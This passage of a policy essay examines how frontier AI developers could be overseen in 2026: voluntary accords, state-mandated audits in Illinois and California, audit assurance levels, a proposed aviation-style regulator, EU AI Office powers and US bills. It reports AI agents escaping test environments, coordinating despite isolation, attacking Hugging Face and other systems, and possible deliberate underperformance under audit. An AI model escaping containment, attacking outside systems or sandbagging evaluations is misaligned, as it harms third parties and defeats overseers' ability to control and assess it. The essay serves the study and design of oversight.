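No such body exists yet. On 3 September the administration was reportedly still considering one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Later that month it instead chose the White House accord, under which each company picks its own auditor.

Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The milestones the White House announced do not include a common test or a body to run one.

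Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be operating before the end of 2026. In August he stepped down from running Google's AI efforts, and he is now chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The administration's next scheduled statement on the subject is a report on AI's risks and opportunities from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal agencies that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days, so its report is due around the start of February.

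## The case for auditors required by law

Under the White House accord, companies have only promised to hire outside auditors. Supporters of compulsory audits want to make this a legal duty. The state would require audits and set conditions for who may perform them, and private firms would carry them out. Government would not have to test models itself, and developers would not all depend on one standards body.

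Two American states have each enacted about half of this arrangement. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 but will not license the auditors. California will approve and register auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire any.

### Regulatory markets

The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who praised Hassabis's plan. They argue that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They propose that governments require companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcome, the private regulators would compete on how to achieve it, and the government could withdraw a regulator's licence.

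Suppose a government decides that no model may give an amateur substantial help making a biological weapon. One private regulator might have biologists question each model for a month. Another might make developers remove certain papers from the training data and then watch how customers use the model. A developer would have to sign up with a regulator but could pick whichever was cheaper or less disruptive. If a regulator's clients kept releasing models that gave amateurs such help, the government would revoke that regulator's licence.

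Using private regulators is attractive in a field where nobody yet knows which methods work, because several can be tried at once and the bad ones dropped. But the government has to be able to tell when a private regulator is failing. For self-driving cars, it could compare crash rates. AI catastrophes should be too rare for that kind of comparison, so the government would have to look at earlier signs, such as agents escaping from test environments, or repeat some of the private regulators' tests. It would then need some of the expertise it was supposed to be able to leave to the private regulators.

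The 2026 audit proposals would require less of private firms, because an auditor checks a company and reports on it but does not write its rules.

### What an auditor should examine

Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists to do AI audits themselves, and they don't want any single institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. But they also think a purely private system could turn into "compliance theater". They therefore argue that government should set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, and act against negligent or misleading audits.

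The paper's best argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones give careless developers a competitive advantage. Audits take money and staff time, which careless developers would save by skipping them, and the public would remain exposed to the worst of the industry. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the idea, but the argument holds up regardless.

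The paper proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. For example, an audit of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they didn't run on that version. An audit can also become outdated after a small change, such as when a company loosens a filter or gives a model a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out as part of an agent that takes many steps. And a company may protect its public service well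 but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for how it used its chips may have carried out a large training run that it never mentioned to the auditor.

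### Four levels of assurance

The paper calls its four levels of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can use | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | The system behaved as reported in these tests, if what the company told the auditor is true |
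| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to models' inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; safety cases; past incidents; staff from several departments | The company's practices broadly match its claims, though deliberate deception could have gone unnoticed |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuing oversight | Full access to the inner workings of all models; authority to examine any area of concern | Even subtle errors are unlikely, and the company would have found it hard to deceive the auditor |
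| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | The company is not hiding anything that would materially change the result |

On this scale, SecureBio's four days with Astra fall well short of the lowest level. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach AAL-1. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 it forecast that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising their methods.

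The extra time at AAL-2 would let an auditor repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, investigate whether a model was deliberately underperforming, and check statistically that the model under audit is the one customers get.

A reader of an audit at either of the two lower levels still has to assume that the company is honest. An auditor who repeated a company's tests would have a good chance of noticing a mistake like OpenAI's misconfigured health test with Astra, but might never hear of a dangerous model that the company kept off its list of systems. The public has long mistaken clean financial audits for a guarantee against fraud, and could easily misread AI audits the same way. Stating the audit's level on the front page of every report would help prevent this.

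### What the three laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both backed it (Malackowski and Malackowski, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026).

CIO Dive reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September. SB 813 creates a way for the state to recognise expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

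| Law | Who it covers | What the audit covers | Who receives the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework and with the Act's publication and reporting duties | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy and send it to two state offices | Up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one |
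| California SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | Auditors that want state recognition | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, if a company chooses an audit | No rule for individual audits; recognised auditors send the state a yearly report on their methods | The auditor can lose its recognition |
| California AB 1405 (registration compulsory from 2029) | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law | Those controls, processes or systems | The company under audit | The state can remove the auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general |

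### What an Illinois audit would show

California and New York already make large developers publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work, and compares it with the audits European law requires of online services.

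The Act will affect few companies at first. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It adds that the Act applies to developers anywhere if people in Illinois can use their models.

Each large developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover internal use as well as public releases, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge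 have enough power to do their jobs.

The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether the framework is strict enough. A developer that promises four weeks of biological testing before each release and does three would have to explain the deviation. Another that promises only to decide case by case how much testing a model needs could pass after a single day of testing. The audit also wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, because a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

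The auditor also doesn't have to check whether developers meet their duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section of the Act from the one the audit covers. An auditor would look at how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but might never ask whether it reported them all.

The Act gives the auditor fairly generous access. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These precautions are sensible for model weights and weapons research, but they would mostly make the auditor's work harder if applied to the minutes of a safety meeting.

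The state sees less than the auditor. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify its redactions where it safely can, but the Act gives neither office a right to the full report on request. This is hard to defend, because only the attorney general can sue over violations, and the evidence for a case may be in the passages the developer removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving some regulators the full version, which would protect trade secrets from competitors just as well.

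The penalties are small. Even for the smallest company the Act covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. A bad audit also can't stop a release. But a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, unlike one that violated the 2023 commitments to the White House. Customers would also be able to read about the violation.

A future federal law could replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply with federal rules instead if those rules require independent audits that are at least roughly equivalent. The White House accord would be unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

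### How California approves auditors

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide what expertise an auditor needs to be recognised. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether the auditor has technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending auditors for failings such as misleading reports, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

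The law states that it doesn't require anyone to hire a recognised auditor or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

AB 1405 is stricter, because from 2029 nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors register by supplying their contact details, any certifications, their procedures and a description of their services, not by passing an exam, and that the state must make clear it isn't endorsing them.

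The conduct rules matter more. A registered auditor can't audit its own work. It can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the past 12 months, was responsible for what is being audited. Its staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Its report must disclose any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead.

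An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them take one as soon as the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes for such a job a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves in either direction between auditor and company.

These rules may cover few frontier safety audits for some time. California's frontier law requires no audits. Under AB 1405, auditors list the California laws they work under, so an audit done only to comply with Illinois law probably falls outside it.

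### Whether an audit protects a developer in court

California considered giving developers much more legal protection than it did in the end. In 2025 the law firm Pillsbury described the original SB 813 as offering a "certification shield". Private organisations chosen by the attorney general would have certified models and could have withdrawn certificates. This scheme was much closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea than the law California passed.

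If an AI agent running a factory overheated a machine and burned the building down, the owner might sue the model's developer. Under the original bill, the developer could have used its certificate as a defence against liability. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the owner could have tried to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court can weigh it with the other evidence, and the owner can argue that the auditor missed the fault.

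The Illinois Act gives developers no such protection, and their duties under other laws still apply. But it doesn't let private citizens sue over violations of the Act itself.

California was right to drop the shield. In a voluntary system, it would have had the advantage of giving developers a reason to seek audits, but it would also have made a certificate from a lenient auditor extremely valuable. The final wording keeps some of the incentive, because a careful audit may still help persuade a court that the developer acted responsibly.

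### Competition between lenient auditors

Developers that choose and pay their own auditors may look for lenient ones, and auditors may be lenient to get the work. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists perverse incentives and limited independence among the problems of AI evaluation, and proposes an international body of developers and evaluators to coordinate evaluations.

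Auditors of frontier AI also have very few potential clients, so they risk depending on them financially, as a standards body funded by a handful of developers would. Brundage and colleagues point to accounting scandals such as Enron, where auditors relied heavily on a few large clients.

Hadfield and Clark would keep auditors strict by threatening to revoke their licences. Illinois can't do this because it doesn't license auditors. It does forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. Neither rule stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Requiring the developer to publish its reasons for the change, and letting the old auditor reply, would be an easy improvement.

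Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to make this kind of shopping harder, along with public disclosure of financial ties. They also propose an accreditation body, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which would provide the threat that Illinois lacks.

They also hope the market will reward strict auditors, because insurers, investors and business customers want audits they can trust. That is plausible for losses these buyers would bear themselves, such as those from a faulty product, but much less so for a pandemic, where most of the victims would have had no part in choosing the auditor.

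### A yearly audit of a fast-moving company

A developer can release several models between annual audits. The Illinois Act also doesn't require developers to start hiring auditors until 2028, so the first reports may not appear until late that year or later. Lawmakers pushed the start back from 2027, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

A yearly audit can examine every release since the previous audit. If a developer launched four models and skipped a promised test on the second, the auditor could notice months later that the test record was missing. That might discourage staff from skipping the next test, but it would not help anyone the second model had already harmed.

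Yearly checks suit a company's governance, which changes slowly. For things that change faster, Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of what changes from day to day. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, a conclusion about a model without internet access would expire when the company gave the model that access.

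Illinois requires none of this. Its closest equivalent is the transparency report that developers must publish with each new model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this report includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer writes the report itself, and months may pass before the auditor checks it.

### Auditing without a settled standard

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but frontier AI safety has no equivalent. Malackowski and Malackowski complain that the law requires an audit but describes "a profession that does not exist".

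Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, told Rewind 93.5 that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. He is probably right that someone will take the job, but the two kinds of firm have different strengths. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, while specialists are more likely to notice when a procedure for testing models makes no sense. Brundage and colleagues propose that the two work together, with one lead auditor and several subcontractors.

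The company's own framework can also serve as a standard for now. An auditor doesn't need an industry rulebook to check whether OpenAI paused the work its policy required it to pause. But if one company's promises are demanding and another's are vague, auditors could report full compliance at both, so readers would have to compare the frameworks themselves.

Waiting for agreed standards would have drawbacks too. Auditors learn what to ask by doing audits, and Brundage and colleagues note that many industries brought in serious outside checks only after a disaster, as with American drug approval after a medicine killed over 100 people in 1937. Illinois at least requires auditors to explain their methods and the information they reviewed, so that others can criticise and improve on their work. California's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies,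 will help identify standards. California's criteria for recognising auditors are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins.

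## The case for a government regulator

Supporters of a government regulator want someone outside the company to be able to block a release, and they think only a public authority can hold that power over every developer. Auditors and embedded evaluators can report problems but can't stop a release, and a standards body could stop one only after a law made its tests compulsory.

A voluntary scheme covers only the developers that join. Meta has not signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A developer can avoid a law only by staying out of the market it covers.

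A regulator can also insist on evidence. If OpenAI withholds a document from Apollo Research, Apollo can only report that it was withheld. A regulator with legal powers could demand the document, and OpenAI would risk a fine if it sent an incomplete version.

Officials can also handle secrets in a way that private evaluators can't. A regulator bound by a legal duty of confidentiality could read the findings that Anthropic removed from METR's November report, and then order the company to change something without publishing the findings.

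Lastly, a regulator could forbid a release. Today, if a developer and its evaluator disagree about whether a model is safe enough, the developer alone decides.

### A regulator modelled on aviation

The idea goes back at least to May 2023, when Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime that September. Congress enacted neither plan. Anthropic thought at the time that nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, so it supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

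In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that disclosure is no longer enough. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he says could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would base the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

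A developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to let a qualified third party test the model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

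Suppose the testers found that a new model could guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The agency could keep the model off the market until the developer added safeguards that the testers couldn't get around. If customers got around the safeguards a month later, the agency could order the developer to withdraw the model.

The proposal sensibly separates measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. A biologist can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but how much danger the public should accept is a political question, and a company with a product to sell is a poor choice to answer it.

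However, the essay doesn't define unacceptable risk. The FAA checks aircraft against detailed published standards, but frontier AI has no comparable standards, so an early AI regulator would have to rely on judgement for many decisions. That would make its decisions easier to challenge and its power easier to abuse.

The power to block also applies to deployment, but two of the four risks, loss of control and automated research, can cause harm while the model is still inside the company. In aviation, a manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype. Amodei's plan doesn't require similar permission for a training run or for a test that gives agents access to hacking tools. The plan would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack promptly, but might not have prevented it.

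Amodei acknowledges the danger of writing rules too early. He says Anthropic has learned from its own safety framework that a fixed list of requirements can put 95% of the compliance work into things that hardly matter, while leaving out some of the biggest risks. Congress could take years to correct such a list, which is a good reason to put only the four risks and the power to block in the statute and let the agency update the tests. Amodei also accepts that the plan may prove too weak, and thinks governments may need harsher measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

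### What the European Union can demand

The existing body most like Amodei's agency is the European AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The developers' duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish violations until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's investigations normally start with documents. Under *Article 91* in the Commission's edition of the AI Act, it can request the records that the law requires a developer to keep, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. It must give a reason and a deadline, and can impose a fine for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and it has opened a confidential channel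 for whistleblowers.

If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to Europe as a whole, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This is roughly what Altman promised outside evaluators in September, and in Europe a developer that refuses can be fined.

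The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, which would help keep private test questions secret.

Before it appoints an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo, METR and Transluce all signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The agreements don't automatically disqualify them, but may make it harder for these evaluators, some of the most experienced in the field, to show that they are independent.

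Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined. The Commission can instead accept a developer's offer to fix the problem and make that commitment legally binding. Binding commitments would be a big improvement on the voluntary ones that companies have revised or abandoned.

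In an emergency, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

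Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI developer does not need a certificate before it launches a product. It can release a model in Europe unless the Commission intervenes, so the Commission has to spot any danger and act quickly.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories to the code agree to run their own tests and to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to an existing one, or if they searched early but found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce.

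Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has described outside testing of very capable models as a duty under the Act. But the explicit call for outside testers is in the voluntary code, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta could argue that its own tests satisfy the Act, and the Commission would then have to decide whether they do.

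### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent some developers questions about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

On 6 November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that both companies had submitted incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press.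 She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing.

According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May in which its models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. A duty to report is not enough by itself, because it depends on the company noticing the incident and choosing to disclose it. Inspections could help with both problems, but the Commission has relied mainly on written questions.

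Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any such case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that developers must manage the most serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, according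 to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the EU's AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. The Act also exempts some research, although Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as failures to assess risk.

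The Commission has a good argument that the duties start early, but its strongest remedies are poorly suited to unreleased models. The EU can't withdraw a model from its market if the developer uses it only for its own research in California. The Commission could still try to fine the developer, whose sales in Europe would give it a reason to pay. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says developers could also avoid restrictions by claiming that they have shut down the offending model and now use a different one. He suggests that regulators specify precautions in advance, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed a safety problem.

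### State testers without legal powers

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models but don't regulate them. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The EU's AI Office has around 125 staff in total, and they also have to enforce rules on subjects such as copyright and labelling.

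Both testers depend on agreements with the companies. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Neither tester can force a developer to hand over a model or its training records, or fine a company for sending an unrepresentative checkpoint.

The British institute is the best evidence that a government can do this work well. Its simulation found malicious behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own tests had missed. The institute might have received less cooperation if it could also have blocked the model, because a developer's lawyers would probably have wanted to approve every answer first. Governments could keep much of this goodwill by leaving the testing to an institute and giving the legal powers to a separate agency. Developers might still become more guarded, because they would know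 that the agency would see the results. But if testing depends on goodwill, companies with something to hide are the least likely to allow it.

### Proposals in Washington

In May 2026 the Trump administration considered vetting new models before release. In a June essay, Amodei welcomed an executive order from Trump as a small step towards a bigger role for government. The administration has since settled on the voluntary accord, and the Super Intelligence Force has yet to report.

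Members of Congress have been more ambitious. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) describes several of their bills, and *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) covers a later bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft by Senate negotiators.

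| Proposal | Stage reached in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July | License outside assessors; let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Make developers maintain ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Introduced in the Senate on 24 September | Create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day |
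| Senate negotiators' draft | Under discussion in September | Give AI companies a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Announced on 3 September | Permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI |

Under the Schatz and Warner bill, a single violation could cost a developer $3 million, the most that Illinois can charge, in 12 days.

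The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed design. Its sponsors come from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer who chairs the House task force on AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that a developer's duties, including independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, would depend on its size. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that carry out the assessments.

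The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. This goes further than Amodei's plan by covering development as well as release. But "imminent" is a demanding test. If assessors found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer could argue that nothing was imminent until someone tried. Amodei's standard of unacceptable risk would let the government act sooner.

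The bill could also weaken oversight in the short term. It began as part of a 269-page draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the draft, said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That change would be worthwhile if the federal regulator were running by then, but not if the states had to stop enforcing their laws before it had hired anyone.

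Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills. The House recessed in September ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing after the recess, and said the parts of the original draft could form a single bill for a vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next.

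Trump will still be president when the new Congress meets, and he could veto a law that gave the government power to block models. An override would take two-thirds of both chambers. In September, he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and ridiculed industry leaders for requesting regulation. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. Those parts of the FRONTIER Act therefore probably have a better chance of passing than the power to suspend development.

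### Whether a government would use the power well

Amodei acknowledges an old objection from economics, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Europe's experience partly supports this objection. Benifei thinks the AI Office has far too few staff for the risks it faces, and Pandit says it needs far more people and technical skill. A government that can't match industry pay may also lose its best people to the companies they oversee.

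A regulator can get some of the expertise it needs from outside. The EU can appoint outside experts, and the FRONTIER Act would use licensed assessors. The agency would still need enough specialists of its own to recognise a bad test, but far fewer than it would need to run every test itself. Britain has already hired a larger team than this would require.

The risk of political misuse is harder to deal with. A president who could block any model could hold up one from a company that had criticised him and approve a friend's. Amodei would limit the power to his four risks and require protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't describe the protection. It might include procedures like the EU's. Before the Commission fines a company, it has to share its preliminary findings, give the company access to the evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A developer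 can also object to an expert who isn't independent. An American law could add a quick appeal to a court, which would overturn any block the agency couldn't justify with test results.

American developers already face this risk. The Fable 5 suspension relied on export controls, which Congress didn't design for judging the safety of AI models. A statute with defined grounds and a right of appeal could leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

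Political pressure can also make a regulator too timid. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of very serious consequences. The Commission must now decide whether to bring its first major AI cases against two more American companies. If it only asks further questions, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the evidence was weak or the Commission feared retaliation.

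Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a danger from the start because those companies are helping to write the rules. Anthropic has promised substantial financial backing for its own legislative proposal. The proposal may still be sound, and it would subject Anthropic's own models to the tests, but lawmakers should look closely at the choices that could favour Anthropic over its rivals, such as the computing threshold and the list of approved testers. Private auditors are open to the same pressure, and a company can usually replace its auditor but not its regulator.

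Critics also worry that regulation will protect the largest developers, which can best afford to comply. The main proposals deal with this fairly well. Amodei's would apply only above a computing threshold, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a handful of companies. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would face few requirements. The threshold will need regular revision, though, because developers keep getting the same ability from less computing power, and a dangerous model could eventually fall below it.

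### Developers in other countries

A national regulator can keep a foreign model out of its own market, but it can't inspect a laboratory abroad or stop a training run there. The EU has this problem because most of the companies it regulates are American. They answer its questions because they want European customers. Yet the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders, and an EU official told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that this could happen again. Even a regulator with full legal powers may depend on the goodwill of the developer's home government.

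Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules on biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks. Companies could then comply with compatible standards, and regulators could learn from one another's tests. Members would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries, which would give other countries a reason to join. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has proposed talks with the main developers about slowing the technology's growth. By late November, the EU was also considering a global agreement after the American elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Neither effort is likely to get far while Trump opposes regulating the industry.

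Competition with China is a stronger objection to a general slowdown than to a safety regulator. An American agency couldn't inspect a Chinese developer, and if its reviews were slow, American companies could lose ground. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed that their models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. All three companies are subject to American law, so an American regulator could have set rules for those tests without help from other countries.

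## How much outside investigators can find out

A legal right to a company's records, a desk inside the company or an auditor's contract is useful only if someone can use it to work out what happened. In 2026, METR investigated the Hugging Face breach and the risks from AI agents at four frontier developers. These two inquiries show how much a few outsiders can learn.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

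In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

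On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. The security firm CrowdStrike was already helping OpenAI work out what the models had done on the two companies' networks. The assessment team's only members were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood.

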